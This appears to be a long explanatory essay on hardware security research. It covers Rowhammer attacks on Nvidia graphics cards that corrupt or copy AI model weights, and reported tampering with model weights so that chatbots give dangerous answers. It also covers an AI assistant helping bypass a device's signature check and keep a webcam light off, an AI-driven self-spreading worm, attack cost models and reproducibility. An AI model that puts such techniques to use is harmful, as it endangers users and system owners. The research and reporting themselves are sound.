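GPUBreach also made the attacks on AI models more serious. Lin and colleagues changed one instruction in an Nvidia mathematics library, which reduced accuracy from as much as 80 percent to zero without altering a model's weights. They also copied a language model's weights out of the card's memory, whereas the BarraCUDA team had to measure weights one at a time with a fast oscilloscope.

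### Whose flips are whose

GeForge appears to be the source of two figures that are easy to credit to the wrong paper, 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX A6000. Wan and colleagues reported "over 1,100" flips on the RTX 3060 in their conference slides, and none of the other three teams tested that card. Positive Technologies' *Rowhammer vs. Nvidia GPUs* gives GeForge's exact total as 1,171.

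The evidence for the 202 flips is more indirect. *New Rowhammer Attacks on NVIDIA GPUs Allow Full Host System Takeover* credits them to GeForge, but places the researchers at the University of Virginia, which neither the GDDRHammer nor the GeForge team lists as an affiliation. The other papers support the attribution. GPUHammer had only eight flips, and Hu and colleagues found 379 in four banks of one A6000. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) give GeForge's rate on the A6000 as 2.2 flips per bank. At that rate, 202 flips would come from about 92 of the card's 384 banks, which is a plausible number to test.

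Such totals are a poor way to compare the techniques, because individual cards differ so much. Hu and colleagues tested 17 A6000s and found flips on 16. In six hours with the same method, those 16 cards had between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte. GDDRHammer therefore gives two different averages, both correct, of 94.75 flips per bank on the main test card and 129 across all the vulnerable cards.

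This matters for a dispute about whether GeForge's method hammers the important rows more than the decoys, as Wan and colleagues say it does. Lin and colleagues doubt it, partly because GeForge's 2.2 flips per bank on the A6000 is close to GPUHammer's 2.0. That is weak evidence, since the two teams used different cards. Their better argument is that, in experiments, the card merged many repeated requests into one, which would undo much of the extra hammering.

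### Breaking error correction

Error-correcting code (ECC) is the obvious defence. The card stores extra bits that let it repair one flipped bit in each block of memory and detect two. Three flips can look like a single flip somewhere else, and the card then changes the wrong bit. ECC is off by default on these workstation cards because it takes up about 6 percent of the memory and can slow the card by around 10 percent.

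GPUThor, published in September 2026, was the first Rowhammer attack to defeat ECC on a graphics card. Lin and colleagues got around the merging of requests, which let them hammer the important rows much harder. With ECC off, they found between about 73,000 and 378,000 flips per gigabyte on four models of card. Their advertised improvement of 500 to 23,500 times over earlier attacks compares an RTX A5000 with other teams' A6000s. On the A6000 alone, GPUThor produced about 150 times as many flips per gigabyte as GDDRHammer had on its main test card and 28 times as many as it had on its most vulnerable card, so luck with the card can't explain the improvement.

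The number of flips matters so much because blocks with several flips increase faster than the flips themselves. If *F* flips land at random among *N* blocks, about *F*²/2*N* blocks should have exactly two flips and about *F*³/6*N*² should have three. Researchers believe the blocks on these cards are 16 bytes long. At GDDRHammer's average rate, a 48-gigabyte card would have about 50,000 flips in 3.2 billion blocks. The expected number of blocks with two flips is then only 0.4, so ECC would repair nearly all the flips.

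In four banks of the A5000, GPUThor caused about 94,000 flips in 16.8 million blocks. The formulas predict 265 blocks with two flips and 0.5 with three. Lin and colleagues found 306 and 2, so the flips seem to be scattered almost at random. The number of blocks with two flips grows with the square of the total number of flips, so an attack that causes 100 times as many flips produces 10,000 times as many of these blocks.

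The team could test the attack with ECC enabled only on its A6000, because its other cards were in a cloud that didn't offer the setting. The attack caused about one uncorrectable error per hour. Each error makes the card unusable until someone resets it, so an attacker could repeatedly take a shared card offline. After 512 such errors, or nine in one bank, the card qualifies for replacement as defective.

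Lin and colleagues also gained root access with ECC on, under a threat model that also had the IOMMU on. Three bit flips sometimes got past the error correction. Two flips were detected, but the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds afterward, long enough for the attacker's program to use the corrupted data. The evidence for root access with ECC on covers only the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports it on all four cards.

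### Nvidia's changing advice

In July 2025, Nvidia urged customers to turn on ECC, according to The Hacker News (2025). Nvidia added that the risk "varies based on DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings". It gave the GDDRHammer team the same advice and told the GPUBreach team that it might update its security notice. Google, which rents out Nvidia cards, paid the GPUBreach team a $600 reward.

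This was good advice at the time, since every known attack on these cards required ECC to be off. But some customers may not have been able to follow it. The GPUBreach team found two cloud companies that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

The Toronto researchers told Nvidia about GPUThor on 29 April 2026, and Nvidia published a new notice on 21 August. Nvidia now advises using ECC and IOMMU protection, monitoring for memory errors, and limiting untrusted programs, according to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*.

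Monitoring also helps. On the A5000, there were about 300 bit flips for every block that had two flips, so an attacker waiting for an uncorrectable error should cause many corrected ones first. The limits on untrusted programs are easy to apply for a company that uses its own cards, but much harder for one that rents them to strangers.

The researchers gained root access on a real card with the manufacturer's recommended protection switched on. Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, nevertheless calls the attack "partially effective" and such attacks "largely theoretical". The papers report no real victims, but an attack that worked on a real card is hard to call theoretical.

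### What several teams add

The later studies rule out the possibility that GPUHammer's main result, which came from a single card, was due to that card being unusually weak. Hu and colleagues ran GPUHammer's code on the 16 A6000s they had found to be vulnerable, and it flipped bits on all of them. The conference's reviewers gave "independent confirmation" as one of their reasons for accepting the paper, and its code passed a formal artifact check.

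The three teams behind the 2026 page-table attacks worked independently, according to Schneier on Security and *GPU Memory Exploits*, a website about GDDRHammer and GeForge. They are very unlikely to have all misread their results in the same way, so their agreement is excellent evidence that an attacker can exploit page tables on these cards.

The coincidence is less remarkable than it looks because all three teams built on GPUHammer, which had named page tables as a possible target. GPUBreach is independent of the other two 2026 attacks, but it came from the same University of Toronto group as GPUHammer.

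The agreement is also narrower than one would expect from the number of papers. Every team used an A6000. All the cards in the GDDRHammer study had Samsung memory, and the reviewers were concerned that the team had demonstrated its attack on only one model of card, with ECC off. Only the Toronto group has reported the attack on ECC, and it still needs confirmation from a second team, as GPUHammer did in 2025.

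### Chatbots with altered weights

In October 2026, Lyngaas reported for CNN on research by Eclypsium, a hardware security company, into the hardware behind major AI models (*AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, 2026). According to 何 (*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, 2026), Eclypsium altered the weights of models remotely, in under a minute and without users noticing. One altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home.

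This result is more worrying than GPUHammer's because a model that gives one dangerous answer is much harder to spot than one that fails at everything. It also requires more control, since steering a particular answer generally means choosing which weights to change and by how much, while GPUHammer's attacker changed one weight more or less at random. GPUBreach lets an attacker write anywhere in the card's memory, which would presumably make this possible.

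The news reports don't identify Rowhammer as the method, so the research shouldn't count as another confirmation of these attacks. They also don't specify the card, its protections or the access the attacker needed, so it is hard to judge how feasible the attack is. One report says that two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings and that Eclypsium considers the problem wider than Nvidia's products. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such hypothetical scenarios and that strong controls on memory access would block them.

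### From workstation cards to data centres

The A6000 has become the standard target in this research, as the VLP-16 was in lidar research. It is a relevant target because cloud companies rent out A6000s and similar cards. Three of the four models in the GPUThor study were in a cloud. But accelerators made for data centres, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, use HBM, and none of these teams has flipped a bit on one.

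HBM is probably harder to attack than GDDR6, partly because the memory chips in the A100 and H100 have their own error correction, which hides single flips. Nvidia can also divide these cards so that each customer gets separate memory channels, or assign a whole card to one customer, as its confidential computing does. Either arrangement keeps an attacker's data out of the victim's memory banks, which Lin and colleagues say would stop their attack on another customer's model.

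A successful attack on an A6000 doesn't prove much about other cards with graphics memory. The team found no bit flips on the laptop RTX 3080, though they tested only one. Hu and colleagues found none on eight cards of the A6000's successor, the RTX 6000 Ada, despite trying several variations of their improved method.

But the absence of flips on the A100 is weak evidence that HBM is safe. Lin and colleagues tested only four banks of one card, and one of the 17 A6000s in the later study had no flips either. Lin and colleagues also cite laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2, an earlier version of the A100's memory, flipped after about 20,000 openings of a row, compared with about 12,300 for the most vulnerable cell on their A6000.

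Later work in this field also tends to overturn negative results. Hu and colleagues concluded that hammering the important rows harder didn't help, but within months the GPUThor team showed that it helped enormously. The best published rate on the A6000 rose from 16 flips per gigabyte to over 114,000 in little more than a year. According to Lin and colleagues, Nvidia's security notice suggests that Rowhammer may also affect its newer Hopper and Blackwell cards.

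## What the price of an attack counts and leaves out

The prices that researchers and journalists give for these attacks rarely cover the same things. In the table below, the skill column gives an estimate of the skill needed to repeat the attack from a published account. The last column describes the target at the time of the research.

| Attack | Advertised price | What the price covers | Used for discovery | Skill to repeat it | Access | Current product? |
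|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser commands (2019) | Just under $400 | Laser pointer, driver, amplifier | $1,500 laser driver, oscilloscope, motorised mirrors | Basic electronics, careful aiming | Line of sight to the microphone | Yes |
| False lidar echoes (2015) | Under $60 | Laser, light detector, small parts | Pulse generators, oscilloscope | Expert | Line of sight to the sensor | A car sensor, tested indoors |
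| Hiding a pedestrian from lidar (2025) | $2,300 | Roadside system without signal generator, power supplies or laptop | The full $13,700 system | Expert | Roadside | A 2020 sensor, with a person driving |
| Tape on a speed limit sign (2020) | Almost nothing | Tape | Webcam, research classifier, test cars | None | Public road | No, 2016 cars |
| Tesla's Autopilot computer (2023) | About 600 euros | Tools | The same tools, a scrap circuit board | Expert | Computer removed from the car | Yes, in cars on the road |
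| Battering RAM (2025) | Under 50 euros | Memory interposer | Test servers | Soldering, low-level software | Memory slot, server software | Older servers |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Interposer, perhaps also the analyser | Second-hand analyser, test servers | Soldering, expert software | Memory slot, server software | Yes |
| Bit flips in graphics cards (2025–26) | None | Nothing | Ordinary graphics cards | Expert | Permission to run code | An older card that clouds still rent out |

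Even prices for very similar attacks can be hard to compare. Keysight (2025) prices the entire set-up for WireTap but only the interposer for Battering RAM, although Battering RAM doesn't need an analyser. SecurityWeek applied TEE.fail's $1,000 limit to the interposer, so it is unclear whether the limit includes the analyser.

### Costs per discovery, attacker and victim

An attack has costs at three levels. Somebody pays the discovery cost, *D*, once, to find the attack and get it working. Each attacker then pays for equipment, *E*, and for the labour of learning the attack and setting it up, *L*. Each victim costs a further *V*, which includes travel, waiting for an opportunity and any equipment left behind. If *N* attackers each have *M* victims, the average cost per victim is

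*D*/(*N* × *M*) + (*E* + *L*)/*M* + *V*

In an invented example, $100,000 of research leads to an attack with a $50 tool. Each attacker spends $2,000 worth of time learning to use the tool and $100 on each victim. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the tool cost $5,000 instead.

| Attackers | Victims per attacker | Cost per victim, $50 tool | Cost per victim, $5,000 tool |
|---|---|---|---|
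| 1 | 1 | $102,150 | $107,100 |
| 1 | 100 | $1,121 | $1,170 |
| 100 | 1 | $3,150 | $8,100 |
| 100 | 100 | $131 | $180 |
| 10,000 | 1 | $2,160 | $7,110 |

A tool that costs 100 times as much raises the total cost by only 5 percent when there is one attacker and one victim, but more than triples it when there are 10,000 attackers with one victim each. The price of the tool therefore matters most when many people each carry out the attack once or twice, like car owners who want to unlock features in their own Teslas. A gang that attacks hundreds of people can spread the cost of an expensive tool over all of them.

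Publication also spares later attackers the cost of discovery. Once researchers have spent the $100,000 to discover an attack and published instructions, the next attacker pays $2,150 to attack the first victim, and the tool accounts for about 2 percent of that. If the paper leaves out important details, the next attacker has to pay to rediscover them.

A headline price usually covers only *E*, partly because *E* is easy to measure. Researchers have receipts for the parts they bought but seldom record how many hours they worked. The price may cover only part of *E* if the laboratory already owned some of the equipment, such as an oscilloscope. Researchers can't give a single figure for *L* because it depends on who the attacker is. They have even less evidence about *V*, since they normally test equipment they own and don't have to get past a locked door to reach it.

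Reporting *E* is reasonable if the dispute is about whether ordinary people can afford the tools. It misleads readers who take *E* as the cost of the whole attack. McAfee's strip of tape cost almost nothing, but it followed 18 months of work by a professional team.

Attackers may also have to pay the discovery cost more than once. A sticker designed for one car's camera may fail on another's, and an attack that relies on a lidar's predictable timing doesn't work on one with random timing. In such cases, attackers must repeat some of the research for each new model. This helps defenders, because a manufacturer can change its design and make attackers start again, even if their tools cost no more than before.

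### When the price of the tool decides

An attacker who wants to make money should go ahead if

*M* × (*p* × *G* − *V* − *q* × *F*) > *E* + *L*

Here *G* is the gain from a successful attack, *p* is the chance that it works, *F* is the loss from getting caught, and *q* is the chance of getting caught. If the part in brackets is negative, the attacker loses money on average with each victim, even if the tool is free. If it is positive but small, the price of the tool can determine whether the attack is profitable.

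An attacker gains little from breaking into a game console. In *A Security Architect's View of Printed Circuit Board Attacks* (2025), Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor explain that the parts an attacker has to reach on a circuit board are between a hundred and a million times larger than those inside a chip. Soldering irons and cheap debugging tools are often enough for a board, while a chip requires instruments such as microprobing stations. When Microsoft designed the Xbox One, it defended every exposed pin on the board but did not worry about tampering inside the chips, because that would cost an attacker more than several video games.

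Microsoft had made a similar calculation for the original Xbox, which sent a secret key unencrypted from one chip to another. Microsoft assumed that the connection was too fast for amateurs to record, and that nobody with advanced equipment would want to. Hackers recorded the key anyway and published it.

The mistake was to compare the price of a fast instrument with what one pirate could gain. Only one person needed the instrument, because everyone else could use the published key. In the formula, publishing the key moved the instrument's price from *E*, which every attacker pays, to *D*, which somebody pays once. Microsoft then changed the key but not the hardware, so hackers could extract the new key in the same way.

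Equipment can also belong in *V*. If an attacker hides a circuit in a replacement phone screen or leaves a board in a server, they need another one for each victim. In the illustration above, equipment for 100 victims would then cost $5,000 with the cheap tool or $500,000 with the expensive one. The case for building an attack from cheap parts is strongest here, because the tool's cost per victim doesn't fall as the number of victims grows.

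Other attacks depend mainly on access. For an outsider, nearly all the difficulty of TEE.fail is in reaching the memory slot and compromising the operating system's kernel. A news report that Schneier quotes calls it a "three-minute attack", which makes the labour per victim look smaller than it is. Skill was the bigger obstacle to the Tesla attack, and the risk of detection matters more to someone flipping bits in a rented graphics card.

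### Famous attacks and their causes

A manufacturer can know what an attack costs without knowing how to stop it. Harrison and colleagues examined more than fifty attacks on circuit boards and found that, in many papers on new defences, researchers had misunderstood the attacks they cited. These researchers proposed detecting tampering by measuring a board's electrical properties or inspecting it with cameras or X-rays. To motivate their work, they repeatedly cited Bloomberg's 2018 story about spy chips on servers, "modchips" that let game consoles run pirated games, and equipment that American intelligence agencies had altered in transit.

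Most of these attacks, real or alleged, depended on ordinary mistakes in digital security. Some devices ran stored software without checking who had written it, and others sent secrets across the board unencrypted or accepted any component that somebody plugged in. Manufacturers already know how to prevent this with digital signatures, encryption and authentication.

The Bloomberg story gave so few technical details that researchers had to guess how the alleged spy chip worked. One built a plausible version that altered a server controller's software as the controller loaded it. This worked because the controller didn't check the software's signature. A signature check would have blocked the attack regardless of the chip's size or position.

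Another researcher attached a tiny microcontroller to a commercial router and used it to change the router's security settings. WIRED reported the attack under a headline about spy chips that cost "as little as $200". The administrator's connection inside the router had no password. A strong password would probably have stopped the same kind of implant even if it had cost $200,000, so the price was of little use to anyone designing a defence.

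Harrison and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use attacks on products with no basic protection to justify new countermeasures. Such attacks show that the product needed a defence, but not that existing defences fail. The criticism is more credible because it applies to some of their own earlier papers, which also cited the Bloomberg story.

The later consoles support their argument. In the last version of the Xbox 360, Microsoft added random delays and repeated checks to the start-up software and improved the filtering of the chip's reset signal. According to the review, there was no known successful tampering with that version or with the Xbox One. But Microsoft needed two generations of consoles and many failed fixes to reach this level of protection, so the advice to "use the standard protections" is harder to follow than it sounds.

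Digital security also can't protect everything. An analogue signal from a sensor carries no signature, and Harrison and colleagues recommend tamper detection for such parts. Encrypting a sensor's output wouldn't help when a microphone responds to light or a lidar accepts a false echo, because the false information is already in the signal.

### How AI assistants change time and skill

AI assistants could reduce *D* and *L*, because both consist largely of skilled people's time. They don't make a laser cheaper or give an attacker physical access to a data centre. In his May 2026 slides for GlobalPlatform, O'Donoghue listed "Agentic AI (new topic)" among the things that affect how long it takes to find and exploit a software vulnerability, but he didn't suggest how many points an evaluator should take off for it.

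The most striking evidence so far is an anecdote from Chaz Schlarp's *Everything I own, owned* (2026). He asked Claude Opus 5 to work out how five of his computer accessories operated and how their update systems could be used. TechRadar's *Amazon security engineer hacks PC accessories with Claude Opus* identifies him as a senior security engineer at Amazon. Claude worked for about 13 hours in total, and Schlarp typed 98 prompts over two weeks of evenings.

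One result was a change to a webcam's built-in software that kept the recording light off while the camera was filming. Schlarp confirmed this on the camera itself. For a video capture device, he started Claude before going to bed and had a working update tool when he woke up.

Four of the five accessories had no serious protection against altered software. The fifth, a Wi-Fi lamp, checked the manufacturer's signature during updates, and Claude found a way around the check. Its work on the lamp took 2.4 hours in total. Schlarp writes that such attacks used to require a significant investment for each device model. If he is right, AI is reducing the discovery work that attackers have to repeat for every new product.

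But the 13 hours are Claude's working time, and Schlarp doesn't say how long he would have needed without it. He also knew what to ask for and could tell whether the answers made sense. He had not yet dared to install altered software on his monitor because it was expensive, which shows that the price of a spare device can still matter when the labour is cheap.

Controlled measurements are more limited. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) had 24 novices and 24 experts each analyse two programs, with AI help on one chosen at random. The help raised the novices' comprehension rate by about 98 percent, to the experts' level. The experts gained little, and false suggestions sometimes hindered them when they looked for vulnerabilities.

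This is good evidence that AI can replace some expertise, but the task was to read software and involved no physical device. The researchers recruited the participants in 2024 and 2025, when AI models were much weaker than current ones, so experts might gain more today. If the result also applies to hardware, evaluators may need to adjust their scores for expertise at least as much as those for time.

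Tests on hardware tasks mostly measure what an AI system can do by itself. In *ProcReverser*, Lyu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had a team of AI agents design and run experiments to discover hidden features of processors, such as how a processor predicts a program's next step. Some side-channel attacks require this knowledge. The agents gave the correct answer in 81.3 percent of attempts on one commercial chip.

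The result probably doesn't depend on the model having seen that chip's public design in training, because the agents scored 83 percent on a simulated processor whose settings the researchers had hidden. On both processors, a single agent without the evidence checks was right less than a fifth of the time. The agents answered 93.8 percent of the questions about the commercial chip correctly at least once in five attempts, but that is less useful to an attacker, who wouldn't know which attempt to believe.

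In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI to find 39 previously unreported ways for an iPhone app to measure what the phone is doing. An app could combine these measurements with known ones to identify, with 98.1 percent accuracy, which of 100 other apps was open. The researchers point out that power and electromagnetic side channels would require different measurement tools. So their result suggests a large reduction in *D* for attacks that need only software, but provides little evidence about attacks that need a probe.

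AI models often give correct advice about physical attacks but explain it incompletely. *CESBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on questions about side channels, fault injection and related defences. The models correctly judged whether a security claim was true 88.5 percent of the time, but their explanations of the correct answers earned only 53.4 percent of the marks. An attacker with a test bench can test the advice directly, while a manufacturer that relies on a bad explanation may not discover the error until the product is on sale.

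High scores can also come from a shortcut. *AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that models found 75 to 83 percent of the bugs that competition organisers had planted in open-source chip designs. The models did this largely by comparing the altered code with the original, which someone attacking a secret commercial design does not have. When the researchers rewrote the code without changing what it did, detection accuracy fell by as much as 78.6 percent.

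The clearest measurement on a real fault-injection bench is of learning algorithms designed for the task, not a general AI assistant. *GlitchLab* (Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), from the instrument maker Keysight, used these algorithms to choose the voltage, timing and length of each disturbance. On two of three target programs, they found a useful fault in 2 to 85 times fewer attempts than existing search methods. On the third, a password check, they succeeded, while the existing methods found nothing in 5,000 attempts.

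The researchers assumed that someone had already connected the equipment and found a way to disturb the chip, so the saving applies only to the search. They tested three boards of the same model, and Keysight sells equipment for this kind of work. Still, the search can take much of the time in a fault attack, and an attacker has to repeat at least some of it on each new type of chip.

Only the software study measured how much AI help changed people's performance. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reports that only 12 percent of papers in this field compare AI agents with humans. It's therefore too early to say how much AI reduces the labour in a hardware attack.

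The cost formula can at least show where a reduction would matter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI cuts the research cost in the earlier illustration from $100,000 to $20,000 and each attacker's labour from $2,000 to $500, while the advertised price of the attack stays at $50. With 100 attackers and one victim each, the cost per victim falls from $3,150 to $850. With 100 victims each, it falls only from about $131 to $108, because most of the money goes on reaching the victims.

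## Whether other teams can repeat the attack

Publishing an attack saves the work of discovering it, both for later attackers and for researchers who want to check the result. Checking is worthwhile because a result from one laboratory may depend on an unusual device, a lucky setting or a mistake. The leading security conferences now examine the materials behind many of their papers, but these checks work much better for software than for lasers and circuit boards.

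### What the badges require

Conferences call this process artifact evaluation. An artifact is anything that supports a paper besides its text, such as code, data or a piece of hardware. Volunteer reviewers can award it up to three badges, which USENIX Security, one of the leading conferences, defined in 2025:

- **Available** means that the materials are in a permanent public archive. They don't have to work.
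- **Functional** means that the materials are documented and complete, and that the software runs.
- **Reproduced** means that the reviewers used the materials to get the paper's main results, within an allowed tolerance.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that the middle badge shows that code can produce results, but not that the code produced the numbers in the paper.

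In 2025, USENIX expected researchers to share their artifacts by default once their paper was accepted. For 2026, it rejects papers unless researchers provide the artifacts at submission or give a convincing reason why they can't. The other two badges are still optional. All three are optional at IEEE S&P, another leading conference.

The counts below come from secartifacts, a website that publishes evaluation results, and *USENIX Security*, a page of statistics about that conference.

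| Conference | Available | Functional | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2024 | 142 | 126 | 99 |
| USENIX Security 2025 | 394 | 204 | 150 |
| USENIX Security 2026 (partial) | 149 | 51 | 44 |
| NDSS 2025 | 61 | 59 | 45 |
| NDSS 2026 | 112 | 97 | 70 |
| IEEE S&P 2026 | 56 | 46 | 37 |

At USENIX Security, the number of available artifacts nearly tripled in 2025, while the number of reproduced results rose by about half, so the share of artifacts with the reproduced badge fell from 70 to 38 percent. The research probably didn't get worse, since authors who volunteered under the old rules likely had better-prepared code than those who had to take part.

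It is less clear how much the rules increased sharing itself. ReproDB's *Systems vs. Security*, which compares conferences, describes such mandates as the most effective way to raise participation because they more than doubled it in a single year. Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, searched nearly 9,000 papers published since 2000 and found that sharing had grown steadily, but that policy changes did not consistently increase it. Both findings could be right if many authors were already putting their code online without having it evaluated.

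### When the result depends on a device

A reviewer checking an attack on a chip may not own the chip, the probe or the oscilloscope. Under USENIX Security's *Submission instructions* for 2026, authors whose work needs special hardware, or is itself hardware, should make sure that reviewers can access it, perhaps by remote login. IEEE S&P requires a functional artifact to be usable on machines other than the authors', even if it needs specialised hardware.

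Remote login works well for a server or a graphics card, but it's not much use for a laser attack on a smart speaker, because somebody in the authors' laboratory still has to aim the laser. Reviewers who log in remotely also use the original equipment, so by ACM's definition they reproduce the result rather than replicate it. They can discover that the code doesn't do what the paper describes, but not whether the attack would work with a $50 circuit that another team has built, which is what readers of such a paper most need to know.

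In its 2026 *Call for Artifacts*, the wireless security conference ACM WiSec offers to certify artifacts as "replicable", continuing an effort that began in 2017. But *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that WiSec's instructions asked for a virtual machine with a script to generate each figure and table. A reviewer can use that to check the analysis of a radio experiment without transmitting anything.

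Recent physical attacks have received different sets of badges. At IEEE S&P in 2026, GPUBreach, which needs only a graphics card, received all three. GDDRHammer did not receive the reproduced badge, and Battering RAM received only the available badge. Secartifacts also lists only the available badge for two physical attacks at NDSS, one on cameras that track a moving target and one on keyboards. It lists the same for a near-ultrasonic attack at USENIX Security 2026 on AI models that take spoken commands.

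Authors choose which badges to apply for, so a missing badge doesn't mean that reviewers tried the attack and failed. The Battering RAM team published what others need to build its circuit, so its attack may be easier to repeat than its single badge suggests. Reviewers can also award the reproduced badge without repeating the whole attack. One NDSS paper with that badge describes reading the structure of AI models from a graphics card's electromagnetic emissions. Under the badge's definition, reviewers could have confirmed that result from the authors' recordings without measuring a card themselves.

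### How much published code runs

*Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023), the first large study of the problem, found that very little of the research was easy to check. It examined 744 papers that used machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. The researchers chose machine learning partly because it needs less specialised equipment than fields such as wireless security, which should make it one of the easier fields to check. They spent up to an hour getting each program to work, and counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5 percent of the published figure.

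Only 298 of the 744 papers came with code. About 44 percent of that code ran, and 20 percent gave the same results. Those 59 papers are about 8 percent of the total.

Those papers are now several years old, and most predate artifact evaluation at the leading conferences. The 2025 study by Olszewski and colleagues covered four more applied conferences, two of which had evaluated artifacts since 2017. In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tested only artifacts that had earned the highest badge.

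| Study | Sample | Share that ran | Share that needed unavailable hardware, software or licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olszewski and colleagues (2023) | Code from 298 papers | 44% | Not reported |
| Olszewski and colleagues (2025) | 579 artifacts from 2,009 papers | 35% | 11% |
| Mirkovic and colleagues (2026) | 97 artifacts with the reproduced badge | 44% | 24% |

The last row is the most discouraging, because conference reviewers had already reproduced the main results of all 97 artifacts. Ballon reports in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, a news article from the researchers' institute, that about 12 percent of the artifacts were missing or incomplete. Only 23 ran with less than ten minutes of work, and three that had worked during evaluation were unusable four months later.

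All three studies generally allowed about an hour per artifact, so these figures measure how easy the code is to use. They don't show that the remaining results are wrong. A team that wants to build on a particular attack will spend much longer on it.

In the 2025 study, the share of all papers with working code rose from under 1 percent in 2013 to 21 percent in 2023, so the averages understate the recent share.

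Artifact evaluation may have helped. At ACSAC, one of the two conferences that had it, evaluated artifacts ran more often than those that weren't evaluated, by somewhere between 7 and 54 percentage points. At WiSec, there was no clear difference. ACSAC's reviewers spend a month going back and forth with authors, which could explain its better result, but authors with good code may also be more willing to submit it for evaluation.

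*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* is harsher, but it overstates the 2023 study by citing it as evidence that evaluation committees improved neither the availability nor the functionality of artifacts. The study's statistical test covered only availability, and Olszewski and colleagues noticed that evaluated artifacts worked more often.

AI could do some of this checking. In *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) built an agent that set up 28 percent of the artifacts that people had managed to run. Newer models would probably do better, but an AI agent can't set up a device that the reviewers don't have.

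An artifact can run and still provide no evidence for its paper's claim. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) describes tests of artifacts from 18 papers on using AI to confirm software vulnerabilities. Eleven of them completed their intended work. In a separate set of 102 cases, 58 had scripts that named a different vulnerability from the one the case was supposed to test.

### Whether commodity hardware helps

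Commodity hardware makes it cheaper to try to repeat an attack. A second team could run GPUHammer's code on 16 cards because the same model was available to it, but a team needs a very fast oscilloscope to repeat the BarraCUDA attack on Nvidia's Jetson boards.

But even cheap equipment can be missing when someone tries to repeat an attack. In the 2025 study, some artifacts with the reproduced badge still failed because they needed extra hardware, such as Apple AirTags and Android devices, which are easy to buy. With hundreds of artifacts to test, the researchers understandably relied mostly on equipment they already had. Someone interested in one attack would buy the AirTag, so these failures are weak evidence against commodity hardware in general. They do show that a cheap device can be as much of an obstacle as an expensive one in a large survey or a volunteer's review.

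A more important advantage of cheap targets is that a team can test several. This matters because units of the same product differ, as the bit-flip tests on graphics cards showed. If a share *v* of all units is vulnerable, a team that tests *k* randomly chosen units finds no vulnerable one with probability

(1 − *v*)*ᵏ*

If half of all units are vulnerable, the chance of finding no vulnerable unit is 50 percent for a team with one unit and 0.4 percent for a team with eight.

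The same formula shows how much a failed attempt can rule out. Researchers found no flips on eight cards of a newer model. If 31 percent of all cards of that model were vulnerable, the chance of picking eight that were not would be only 5 percent. The result is decent evidence that fewer than about a third are vulnerable to that method. If 20 cards had shown no flips, the limit would fall to 14 percent. Eight cards from one production batch would be weaker evidence, because they might all be resistant or vulnerable for the same reason.

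Manufacturers also change consumer products, often without announcing it. A newer version may have a different camera or microphone cover, and a software update may block a command that used to work. If a second team can't repeat an attack two years later, the original result may have been wrong, the second team may have an unusual unit, or the manufacturer may have fixed the weakness. The team can't easily tell which unless the original paper recorded the exact hardware and software versions and somebody has kept a device that matches them.

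Researchers who study software have the same problem. In *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) looked at earlier studies of code on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and found that some features of that code had changed over time, which could lead a repeat study to different conclusions. But old versions of a web page are usually easier to find than a smart speaker that has never been updated.

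The attacker's cheap parts can vary too. The laser pointers in the "Light Commands" study, for example, were mislabelled. A second team that bought the same model and relied on the label might get a much longer range than expected, or might injure their eyes.

A calibrated instrument solves this problem. If a paper reports that an attack needed 5 mW at the microphone, any laboratory with a good power meter can set a laser of any brand to 5 mW, even after the original pointer has gone out of production.

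Good instruments also make failures easier to interpret. A team that repeated the BarraCUDA attack with too slow an oscilloscope would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the chip was safe. Fewer teams can try an attack that needs specialised equipment, but a well-equipped team learns more from a failed attempt.

Sometimes other teams cannot repeat an attack exactly, whatever the equipment costs, because the original researchers withheld details. The team that fooled two commercial cars with posters did not name the brands, so others cannot buy the same models and check the result.

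### An AI worm with missing details

Researchers may also leave details out because the attack is dangerous. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes an experiment with a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Earlier worms relied on weaknesses their makers had chosen in advance, while this one used an AI model to choose how to attack each machine. It reached about 62 percent of the 33 machines in a closed virtual network.

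The researchers used an AI model that anyone can download and that runs on a single graphics card. Public debate had concentrated on the most powerful models, and the researchers wanted to find out whether small, free ones were too weak to be a serious threat. A success with the best commercial model would not have answered that question. The company behind such a model might also be able to stop the worm by refusing its requests, which it couldn't do if the model ran on a computer it didn't control.

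Guan and colleagues have not released the code. They also left out the model's name and parts of the design of the software around it, after asking Canadian authorities for advice on how to publish safely. They wanted to make the threat credible enough for scientific scrutiny "without providing a blueprint".

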